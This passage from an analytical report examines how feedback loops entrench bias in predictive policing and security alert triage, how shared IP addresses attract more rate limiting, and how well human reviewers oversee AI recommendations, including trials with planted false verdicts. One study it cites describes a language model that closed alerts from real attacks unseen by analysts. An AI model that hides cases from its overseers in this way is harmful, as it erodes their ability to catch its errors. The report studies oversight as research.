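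If the true crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets almost every patrol. If district A has *a* records and a true rate *p*, and district B has *b* records and a true rate *q*, the chance that the next record comes from A is *ap*/(*ap* + *bq*). When *p* is 10% and *q* is 11%, B's records grow at a slightly higher percentage rate than A's, which brings B more visits and still more records. B's share of patrols tends to 100%, although it has only about 52% of the crime.

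This can take a very long time. If B starts with 20 records against A's 80, the formula implies that the two districts will, on average, have equal numbers of records only when the urn holds about 168 million, so any real police force would still be working with the original bias. If B's true rate were twice A's, B would catch up after about 540 new finds, but its share of the records would then keep rising towards 100%.

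Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The two areas with the most records started with 609 and 379. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of the patrols to the first area, but the simulations moved towards sending 100% there. Each record had a 1% chance of expiring each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory, but the results were similar without expiry.

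Residents also report crimes, regardless of where police patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave these reports the same weight as crimes found by patrols, the error shrank but did not disappear. By their formula, the first Oakland area would settle at about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, whatever the starting records. A steady flow of accurate reports therefore eventually removes the effect of bias in the starting records.

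### Correcting for where people looked

The urn goes wrong because it counts finds without allowing for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding more of the finds from districts that police visit often. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they find there. An equivalent method, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, keeps every find and divides it by the probability of the visit. In the example of 80 and 20, a find in A counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a find in B counts as 1/0.2, or 5:

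| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 80 | 20 |
| Visits out of 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Crimes found | 80 | 20 |
| Total without weighting | 160 | 40 |
| Weight of each find | 1.25 | 5 |
| Total with weighting | 180 | 120 |

One round of weighting reduces A's share from 80% to 60%, and further rounds bring it closer to 50%. In simulations with PredPol itself, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right ratio, while the uncorrected ones varied widely from run to run.

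The method fails if some places have no chance of a visit, since no weight can turn zero finds into an estimate. If the chance is very small, a single lucky find could distort the estimate badly. In the earlier example of a SOC that receives 3,000 alerts and reads 16 at random from the lower part of the queue, one real attack in the sample would count as about 180.

Insurance fraud shows why both the weighting and the random element matter. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and learn the truth only about those. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compares this with drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud. In the simulations, an insurer that always took the top claims could fail to learn the true pattern however many it investigated, whereas one that used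 the weighted random draw appeared to learn it.

The urn also sends patrols at random in proportion to a prediction, but its error persists because it learns from raw counts. The insurer's model instead estimates how often a given kind of claim proves fraudulent when investigated. In the policing example, dividing finds by visits would give 10% for both districts and expose the error at once. Sophos's triage system has both safeguards, because it learns from ratios and sends analysts a sample of the cases it would otherwise close.

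### Evidence from other cities

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using crime records from Baltimore. It compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. In all eight settings tested, PredPol's division of patrols among neighbourhoods became less equal over time. The same happened in six settings with hot-spot maps built from a month of records, and in three with maps built from a year of records.

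PredPol was nevertheless fairer on average than the hot-spot maps in most settings, and more accurate. With records of aggravated assault, its bias shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it mostly shifted them towards White ones. The amplification of bias sometimes subsided and returned because the pattern of real crime changed during the year. The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, so it cannot measure bias that was already in the records.

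*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, provides the main field evidence, from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Mohler had helped to develop PredPol's model. Human analysts chose the 20 hot spots for patrol on some days, and the algorithm chose them on others. According to Semsar and colleagues, the trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two sets of days, but it did not examine the long-term effect of feedback. The result is evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more biased than analysts did, but both could have inherited the same bias from the same records.

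### Analysts' hours in place of patrols

Suppose a SOC serves a group of banks and a group of clinics, and each group suffers ten attacks a week. The SOC has 100 analyst hours a week and divides them in proportion to past confirmed attacks, 80 on the banks and 20 on the clinics. Every ten hours of investigation uncovers one attack. Each week the analysts spend 80 hours on the banks and find eight attacks, and spend 20 hours on the clinics and find two. After a year the records show 496 attacks on the banks and 124 on the clinics, which is still a ratio of 80 to 20. The SOC has missed 104 attacks on the banks and 416 on the clinics.

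Dividing each group's weekly finds by its share of the hours gives 8/0.8 for the banks and 2/0.2 for the clinics, or ten attacks each, which is the true figure. But an equal split of the hours would have found five attacks in each group, so the weekly total would still be ten. A manager who judges the SOC by the number of attacks it catches would therefore see no reason to change the split. The bias affects only who gets protected, and the harm here is too little attention to the clinics, whereas the complaint in Oakland was too much attention.

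The analogy holds when analysts find attacks roughly in proportion to the hours they spend looking, and when those findings determine how the next hours are divided. Neither condition always holds. If there were only ten attacks on the banks, analysts cannot find an eleventh, so extra hours there eventually yield less and the records become more equal.

Many victims also discover attacks themselves. Ransomware displays a demand for payment, and a clinic that cannot open its files will call for help whatever its ranking. Such calls weaken the feedback loop, as residents' crime reports do in the urn model. But they do little to reveal quiet attacks such as espionage, and some victims may report less than others. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which forecasts relied only on victims' reports. Districts where people reported less received fewer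 predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

The urn model also assumes fixed crime rates, but attackers can change targets. If they noticed the poorly watched clinics and doubled their attacks there, each hour of monitoring the clinics would uncover twice as many attacks, and the SOC would gradually shift its hours toward them. On the figures above, the clinics would receive half the hours after about 39 weeks, long after most emergencies had ended.

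Security data can be worse than police data in one respect. Police add no records for a district they never visit, but an alert that software closes can enter the training data as harmless. Sophos's engineers prevent this by leaving such alerts out.

### Tests of the loop in alert triage

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this loop directly. A direct test would repeatedly retrain a triage system on verdicts that its own ranking produced and measure how each client's share of attention changed. Ndichu and colleagues found that only 9 of the 87 core studies in their survey used real SOC alerts or working deployments. They list "suppression drift", in which feedback leads a system to suppress more alerts than it should, among the risks that still lack a safeguard.

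The nearest experiment is by Ndichu and Ozawa (2026), in *STRAL*. When its scores shift, their alert screener selects alerts for new labels, half from those near its threshold and half from those with the highest scores. Alerts that score far below the threshold are therefore rarely labelled. On one dataset, retraining raised the share of important alerts caught from 36.1% to 40.3%. However, the retrained model missed 40.1% of the important alerts that the original had caught, while catching 3,000 others, and false alarms rose by 151%. An improved total can thus hide a large change in which alerts get attention. The experiment does not separate alerts by client or show that the choice of which alerts to label caused the losses, so it is only indirect evidence of a feedback loop.

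Feedback loops could also form in other systems. *REFINE* (2026) describes a triage system that, like Sophos's, learns from analysts' decisions about alerts, without a separate record of which alerts were real attacks.

### What a reviewer can correct

A reviewer who sees only the ranked list perpetuates the feedback loop. In the SOC example, the list puts the banks first and analysts found four times as many attacks on the banks that week, so approving the list looks sensible. To notice the bias, the reviewer would also have to know how many hours analysts spent on each group, or what they found when they looked elsewhere. The urn model works the same way if a police chief divides the patrols by hand in proportion to past records. This undermines Vakulov's claim that removing people is what entrenches the bias.

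Closing alerts automatically further limits what a reviewer can see. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that could close alerts before analysts saw them. It closed 31 alerts from real attacks, and 17 attack cases disappeared from the queue. When a fixed rule allowed closure only if the model was very confident and rated the risk below a set limit, 14 of the 31 alerts stayed open and 6 of the 17 cases were recovered, but there were 4.6 more false alarms a day. The other 11 cases were still missing from the queue, so a person checking it could not have found them there.

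Random checks break the feedback loop because they produce evidence that does not depend on the ranking. Software can choose the sample as well as a person can, as long as every case has a known chance of selection and someone or something establishes the truth about each case selected. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets a similar requirement for fraud work, making permission to automate an action depend on how much audit evidence there is and how recent it is.

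Ranking alerts by a second method can also widen what analysts see. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared three triage methods on 74,909 alerts and found that the methods favoured largely different clusters. Alerts that every method ranks low would still go unread.

Accountability is a stronger reason to involve people. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts often used the same data to allocate patrols unequally, but argue that a police chief could be expected to justify the decision, while software makes it look scientific and neutral. This is a reason to have a named person answer for how hours are divided, even if that person is no better than the software at noticing a skew.

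If the SOC set aside ten of its 100 weekly hours for random checks and split them evenly between the banks and the clinics, it would find about 26 attacks a year in each group. That would be enough to show that the banks do not suffer four times as many attacks as the clinics. In a single week of a zero-day attack, the same ten hours would find only about one attack in total. Data from outside the SOC, such as a list of victims recovered from an attacker's server, could correct the bias in its records within a day if the data covered both groups equally well.

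## Measured gaps in protection for shared Internet addresses and civil society

The urn model shows how a skew in past records can persist, but not whether security practice treats some groups worse than others. Two studies have measured such differences. Cloudflare researchers compared how websites treat visitors who share an Internet address with how they treat other visitors. Three security scholars counted how often security companies' public reports cover attacks on civil society, such as charities, activists and journalists.

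### Why subscribers share addresses

A device needs an Internet address to receive replies. IPv4, the older address system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Registries allocated the largest blocks decades ago, mostly to organisations in North America and Europe, and had run out of reserves by the early 2010s. Providers that grew later often put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one public address, using carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). Subscribers do not choose this arrangement and rarely know about it, according to the Cloudflare study *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025). The newer system, IPv6, has plenty of addresses, but adoption is slow.

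Many security tools still treat an address as if it belonged to one person. If one subscriber sends spam, a blocklist that includes the shared address also blocks everyone else who uses it. A rate limit, which caps how many requests an address can make in a given time, counts all the subscribers' requests together.

Data from Akamai, another large network, also show that sharing is most common outside North America and Europe. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) identified shared addresses by their traffic patterns, because requests from many users combine into a smooth daily cycle, while a single household's vary erratically from hour to hour. The method usually detects an address only if at least 50 to 100 subscribers share it. The detected addresses made up 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses but sent 41% of IPv4 requests. Among consumer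 Internet providers, they sent 54% of the traffic in Asia and 51% in Africa, compared with 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. Mobile networks accounted for two-thirds of the African figure.

A shortage of addresses does not fully explain the pattern. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* (Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each country's web traffic is concentrated on a few addresses. Four of the five most concentrated countries were in sub-Saharan Africa, but across all countries the number of addresses per resident had little correlation with concentration. Individual providers' decisions may matter more than scarcity. Giotsas and Fayed found that many networks with more addresses than users still use CGNAT.

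### Cloudflare's comparison

Web requests do not show whether their address is shared, so Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues trained a model to infer it. To find examples of carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), they used route traces from more than 9,000 measurement probes, which revealed where a provider had added a second layer of address translation, and public address records that contained terms such as "cgnat". They also collected addresses from virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, which people choose to use and which also put many users behind one address. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* (2025) reports totals of 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 addresses that were not shared on a large scale.

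The model relies more on the diversity of traffic than on its volume. An automated scanner can send as many requests as a thousand households, but the households use many different browsers and visit unrelated sites. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the examples and tested it on the rest. They kept neighbouring addresses in the same set so that the model could not succeed by recognising a neighbourhood. It classified 98% of the test addresses correctly, and 96% in separate data from proxies and a mobile provider. In most of its errors, it confused VPNs or proxies with CGNAT.

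Giotsas and Fayed then compared the bot rates of CGNAT addresses and other addresses. An address's bot rate is the share of its requests that Cloudflare's bot-detection software scores as automated. The median was 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the others. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses (7% versus 13.1%) because some non-CGNAT addresses sent only bot traffic. Even so, websites rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as the others.

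Giotsas and Fayed concluded that the bot-detection model was resilient to the bias and that the disparity came from rules set by website operators who use Cloudflare. The likely reason is that many people's requests add up under one address. CGNAT addresses sent 16 times as many requests as unshared ones.

An emergency could widen this gap. Suppose a household makes 20 requests a minute and a shared address makes 320. A limit of 400 a minute affects neither. If the site halves the limit to 200 during a zero-day attack, it slows or blocks everyone behind the shared address, while the household remains well below the limit.

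Customers can reduce the problem if they don't count requests by address alone. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting parameters* describes an alternative, "IP with NAT support", which uses a cookie to distinguish visitors who share an address. Salesforce's *eCDN Rate Limiting Rules* recommends this option, but visitors who refuse or clear cookies still share one counter. Cloudflare decides which settings each subscription plan includes, so customers are not solely responsible for their rules.

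Cloudflare studied its own network and judged its own software favourably, and no outsider has repeated the rate-limiting comparison on another network. Hsu and colleagues confirmed the geographic pattern of address sharing but did not measure how websites treat shared addresses. Giotsas and Fayed did not report rate limiting by country. The conclusion that users in Africa and Asia fare worse therefore combines the finding that they share addresses more often with the finding that websites limit shared addresses more often.

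Some of the extra limiting may also have stopped real abuse. An address with a 7% bot rate and 16 times the traffic sends more bot requests in total than a typical unshared address. The published figures do not show how many of the requests that websites limited came from people.

### Attacks on civil society in threat reports

Scholars and officials get much of their knowledge of state-backed hacking from the free reports that security companies publish on hacking campaigns they have investigated. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018 and coded them for the victims' countries, the suspected attackers and the attention given to civil society. Companies wrote 629 of the reports, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. The best-known of these centres is the Citizen Lab at the University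 of Toronto, which Deibert directs.

Of the 629 company reports, 82 (13%) discussed an attack on civil society. Of these, 22 made it their main focus, 30 made it a secondary focus, and 30 mentioned it in passing. Only eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Apart from three operations in Egypt, the companies reported no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America. The much smaller set of independent reports recorded twelve cases in Africa and six in Latin America. Where company reports named a state behind an attack on civil society, 88% of the cases involved China, Russia or Iran.

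A share of 13% does not prove under-reporting, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The independent centres cannot supply that figure either, because they concentrate on civil society, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence is better for APT28, a hacking group attributed to Russian military intelligence, because investigators had counted some of its targets. The Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of targets in one phishing campaign, just behind governments at 24%. SecureWorks, a security company, put the share at 36% in a similar campaign. But only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority. Some of the other reports may have covered operations that didn't target civil society, but the gap is large for a group that attacked it so often.

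Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives. Companies use public reports to advertise their paid intelligence and protection services, which few charities can afford. Companies therefore prefer to report attacks that involve a novel technique, a prominent victim and a well-known attacker. Attacks on activists often have none of these features. The Citizen Lab estimated that one campaign against Tibetan activists cost about $1,000. No company had reported that campaign, although one wrote about the same attacker after the attacker's methods became more sophisticated.

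Companies might also miss these attacks because charities seldom buy their sensors, which would be an example of Vakulov's uneven telemetry. At least one case suggests instead that writers chose which targets to report. A 2018 Trend Micro report on a group called Tropic Trooper listed a domain name containing "tibetnews" in its technical evidence, but described the group's targets as government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. Maschmeyer and colleagues interviewed only one researcher at a security company and say their data cannot establish the cause. They describe the problem as omission, not active discrimination.

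Later work is consistent with their finding but does not test it. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023. Government and defence averaged 65.6 incidents a year and business 48.5, while education and research most often came third. Non-governmental organisations were one of twelve categories. But the study's data come from public reports, so they exclude any attacks that those reports left out. A language model extracted most of the information, and it found 89% of the target sectors mentioned in a sample checked by people.

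Maschmeyer and Smeets, in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, examine which operations attract news coverage. They cite The Mask, a highly sophisticated hacking group that received surprisingly little coverage. Their work is not an independent check on the 2020 study, because it shares an author with that study and concerns the press. No later study appears to have compared company reports with a separate, reasonably complete list of civil-society victims.

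### Whether people prevented the bias

Vakulov claims that removing people from the loop locks in bias, but threat reporting shows that keeping them there is not enough to prevent it. People chose which attacks to investigate and publish, and their reports over a decade are skewed. If researchers or funders use those reports to decide where to look next, the omissions can create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing, even without an algorithm.

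The Cloudflare case is less clear-cut because people wrote the rules that produced the disparity, but software applied them without anyone approving each block. A reviewer might have noticed that many ordinary visitors were using a blocked address. However, Cloudflare handles an average of 78 million requests a second, according to Habib and colleagues, so people could review only a tiny fraction of its decisions. The case shows that rules written by people can be less even-handed than a model's scores, but it does not compare automatic blocking with human review.

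People who know about the problem may not correct it. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 65 network operators, 59% of whom used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about reused addresses, 56% said that CGNAT made the lists inaccurate. The paper also found shared addresses on about 60% of the 151 public blocklists it examined. Operators may have judged that the protection justified some unfair blocking, but the people they blocked had no part in that decision.

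Defenders of human oversight can reply that only people noticed and measured these disparities, which might otherwise have remained unknown. Giotsas and Fayed began by suspecting that CGNAT was an unseen source of bias, a possibility that no rate-limiting rule would have flagged. The Citizen Lab investigated attacks that companies had little commercial reason to publicise.

But these people were researchers who could compare outcomes across many networks, and they were not approving security actions during an incident. Giotsas and Fayed needed a machine-learning model to identify the shared addresses. A website administrator sees that an address has exceeded its limit but not how many people share it. The reply therefore supports giving people the data and authority to audit and change rules much more than it supports requiring their approval for every action.

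### Comparing error rates between groups

Auditors can compare a security system's false-negative and false-positive rates between groups. Sophos measured the false-negative rate for its closed alerts. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. If either rate is clearly higher for one group, the system serves that group worse in that respect, even if its overall accuracy is high.

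Cloudflare's published bot rates are not error rates. They show how often the software labelled requests as bots, but not how often it was right. An invented example shows why the difference matters:

| | Unshared addresses | Shared addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests from bots | 100 | 50 |
| Requests flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Bot requests caught | 90 | 45 |
| Human requests wrongly flagged | 10 | 55 |
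| False-positive rate | 10/900 = 1.1% | 55/950 = 5.8% |
| False-negative rate | 10/100 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% |

The software flags 10% of requests in each group and misses 10% of the bots in each. A comparison of flagging rates would show no bias, yet people behind shared addresses are about five times as likely as others to have a request wrongly flagged. Cloudflare's near-equal medians are compatible with a fair model, but also with a difference of this kind.

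The software can have equal error rates for both groups and still differ on other measures. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human requests and caught 90% of the bots in each group, its precision would be about 91% for unshared addresses and 83% for shared ones, because shared addresses have fewer bots in this example. An auditor therefore has to decide which error matters most. For a rate limit, it may be wrongly shutting people out, which means counting people as well as addresses. For attack detection, missed attacks usually matter more.

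An auditor can randomly check cases to find out which were harmful, but a small group may provide few examples. With only ten known attacks on clinics, one more miss raises the false-negative rate by 10 percentage points.

Unrecorded attacks are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 recorded attacks on companies and 9 of 10 recorded attacks on charities. The false-negative rate is 10% for both groups, so the detector passes the audit. If it also missed 20 attacks on charities that nobody recorded, its true false-negative rate for charities is 21 out of 30, or 70%. An auditor who relied on commercial threat reports for the list of attacks could easily make this mistake.

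## Trials of people working with machine recommendations

Audits measure error rates after an incident. During one, the usual safeguard is a person who reads the software's recommendation and accepts or rejects it. This review improves decisions only if the mistakes that reviewers correct outweigh the ones they introduce.

One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software for flaws, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error, commission and omission. An analyst makes the first by isolating a healthy server on bad advice, and the second by overlooking an intrusion because the software did not flag it. Reviewers can also wrongly reject good advice.

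### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Each analyst judged whether 25 emails were malicious, using screenshots, message text, lists of links and disarmed attachments. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy.

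A control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons for each email, with those it classified as malicious listed first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

With the agent's help, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The accuracy of their verdicts, measured by F1 score, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of malicious emails caught).

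Both results come from a workflow that Bono simulated using the trial data. In Microsoft's product, the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest. In the trial, analysts judged all 25 emails, so Bono combined their verdicts on the emails the agent had flagged with the agent's verdicts on the others. In this simulation, 83% of the speed gain came from shortening the queue and 17% from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and reasons.

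The accuracy gain also says little about the value of human review, because the agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails. Analysts rejected some of its correct warnings, which cut recall from 100% to 88%. Bono also calculated results for a less accurate agent, with precision and recall of 80%:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Analysts alone | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
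| Analysts reviewing what the agent flagged | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The agent clearly outperformed unaided analysts. Analysts working with the agent raised fewer false alarms than the agent alone but missed more attacks, and their F1 was slightly lower.

To test the effect of wrong advice, Bono planted two false verdicts in each queue, with plausible reasons attached. One marked a harmless email as malicious, and the other a malicious email as harmless. Advised analysts were told in their instructions that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

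Advised analysts accepted the false warning 54% of the time. The control group, which received no advice, misjudged the same kind of email 48% of the time, and the difference was not significant. False reassurance had a much larger effect. Advised analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had marked harmless, compared with 17% in the control group.

Bono correctly concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's warnings, but they did tend to accept its judgment when it marked an email as safe. Bono proposes letting the agent close those emails, since analysts will probably agree with it anyway. The same data could support hiding the verdict, because analysts who never saw it caught 83% of the planted attacks.

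However, the control group, which did not see the verdict, wrongly called 35% of harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% among advised analysts. Each queue had 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, so the advice spared an analyst about four false alarms. It also added about 0.3 missed attacks. On these figures, the advice is worth having unless one missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms, as it easily could during a zero-day attack.

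Practitioners have cited the trial's gains in speed and accuracy without mentioning the planted attacks. *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), for example, uses those gains to support dividing work between people and software. The trial used emails from a single company, so it cannot show whether reviewers would notice a ranking that neglects clinics or charities.

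### How other security analysts treated advice

Analysts in a working SOC were more selective. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for a university's SOC and compared its draft reports with those the analysts filed. Across 108 cases between April and July 2026, analysts reused the assistant's text in 91% but kept its verdict in only 67%. They removed its recommended action in 34 cases and never added a stronger one.

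Some of these changes relied on local knowledge. The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. In another case, the assistant reported malware on a computer because the alert's background documentation mentioned the malware, and the analyst rejected the finding.

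Nobody independently checked the analysts' verdicts, so some of the alerts they downgraded may have been real attacks. The six analysts were also experienced volunteers who chose which cases to give the assistant. The study shows that analysts can resist advice, but not how often they were right to do so.

Smaller experiments found both too much trust and too little. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 master's students eight threat reports and varied whether the final recommendation appeared to come from a human expert or an AI. Students tended to disagree with recommendations labelled as AI. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which students with a language model did better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing,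 but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones. Their answers were less reliable when they matched defences to threats such as zero-day exploits.

Experience with the software may explain part of the difference. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) put participants in a simulated SOC and gave them advice, some of it deliberately misleading. Some participants began to accept advice almost automatically after a run of correct recommendations. Others distrusted the software after an early mistake and kept overriding it when its advice improved. Every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of early mistakes from differences between people. If the pattern is real, analysts who have received months of good routine advice could be least critical of it when a new kind of attack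 arrives.

None of these experiments compared hurried analysts with unhurried ones, but an experiment in medicine tested the effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 right ones (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the experts' errors larger. More time may therefore limit the damage from bad advice without making people less likely to follow it.

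Expertise seems to help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on a target-identification task. When the advice was wrong on easy trials, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjustment for age, practice scores and attitudes to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own work, perhaps because crowd workers have little reason to check advice carefully. Microsoft's trial is a reason not to rely on expertise, however, since its participants were professionals doing a familiar task.

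### Risk scores in American courts

Earlier research on courts examined whether human review makes algorithmic decisions fairer. Many American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial see a score for each defendant's estimated risk of missing a court date or being arrested again.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online crowd workers to predict defendants' risk and showed some of them an algorithm's score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They also used the score unevenly, which led to higher risk predictions for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants and added to any bias the score already had.

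In a later experiment, Green and Chen (2020) found that scores also changed how people weighed risk against other aims. A more accurate prediction may not improve a decision if it makes people neglect those aims. Both experiments used lay people, who may behave differently from trained judges.

From June 2011, Kentucky recommended that judges not require money bail from lower-risk defendants. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined the results. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges overrode moderate risk scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson, a researcher, told the outlet that judges interpreted the same "moderate" label as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black ones. The power to override should have let judges correct the score's mistakes, but it became another source of unequal treatment.

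In a later paper, Albright asked why recommendations change decisions. Kentucky had calculated risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendations added in 2011 from the effect of the scores. Judges became more lenient in cases where the new recommendation applied. Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed less for a visible mistake, such as releasing someone who commits another crime, if they followed official advice. Security managers who approve the software's recommendation may gain similar protection from blame, even if they aren't convinced it is correct.

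Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies can still make a faulty algorithm seem safe and shift blame for its errors to frontline staff. Green proposed that agencies produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it.

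This criticism applies to Vakulov's rule and to any law that relies on human oversight without testing it. Anyone who claims that a reviewer makes a system safe should have to prove it, and planting known errors, as Bono did, is a practical way to test the claim. The criticism does not show that review always fails, since Banstola's analysts rejected many recommendations and had useful local knowledge.

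### A manager with 120 requests

Suppose that during a cascading incident, a duty manager has an hour to decide whether to approve 120 containment actions recommended by software, which leaves 30 seconds for each. A proper check, including finding out what a machine does and who depends on it, takes five minutes, so checking all 120 would take ten hours.

If the manager approves all 120 requests without checking any of them, and six are mistakes, 114 approvals will be correct. The manager is formally in the loop although the software has made every decision, and nobody could tell this from the log, which will show 120 human decisions.

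The manager could instead check 12 requests properly and leave 108 waiting. If the 12 are chosen at random, they will contain 0.6 mistakes on average. Suppose 20 requests would interrupt an essential service, and four of the six mistakes are among them. Checking 12 of those 20 would catch 2.4 mistakes on average. This is a better use of the hour, but someone must decide in advance which services are essential and whether the software may act on the other 100 requests without approval.

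Experiments suggest that 30 seconds is too little for a difficult case. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts with AI advice. They took about 17 to 21 seconds per alert and were right 65% to 82% of the time, depending on how the software explained its advice. The alerts were simplified, and Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), mostly inexperienced participants who had to examine network data took 142 to 187 seconds.

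Sending the manager only uncertain cases, as Norris and colleagues propose for vulnerabilities, would shorten the queue, but the manager would not see mistakes the software made with high confidence. Adding managers would help only if each had time to check cases properly, which would take ten managers in this example.

### Conditions for useful review

Reviewers need enough time, but how much they need depends on how hard the recommendations are to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work.

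Better presentation can reduce the work of checking an assistant's findings. Analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study used the assistant on 108 cases, but only three of those came in the first four weeks after they got access. The researchers then made it attach screenshots from the original sources, so that analysts could confirm a finding without repeating the search, and the other 105 cases followed. Other things also changed during the study, but the researchers saw the biggest shift in analysts' attitudes when the screenshots were added.

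Reviewers also need information that does not come from the recommendation. Having them decide before they see the machine's answer helps protect their independence, and *Trusting the Tool* lists this among methods that reduce over-reliance. Because the control group in Microsoft's trial raised so many false alarms, a SOC might do this only for a sample of alerts or for the most consequential actions.

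People may need more than raw data to judge alerts well. The 13 participants in *ContextBuddy* classified 65.4% of alerts correctly when they saw all the available data. They reached 86.5% when software selected the most relevant data and explained its importance, while the software alone reached 75%. When participants could switch between the selection and the full data, their accuracy fell back to 65.4%, though tiredness may have contributed because that condition always came last. Each person also judged only four alerts per condition.

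A reviewer's own knowledge can also introduce prejudice, as in Kentucky. Organisations should therefore record overrides and compare them between groups, as they would a model's errors.

Reviewers need the authority to refuse, and protection when a reasonable refusal turns out badly. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports a survey in which 50% of organisations held the human decision-maker accountable when an AI mistake caused a security failure. In another 18%, no one was clearly accountable. A manager who would be blamed for refusing a recommendation but officially protected for approving it has a strong reason to approve.

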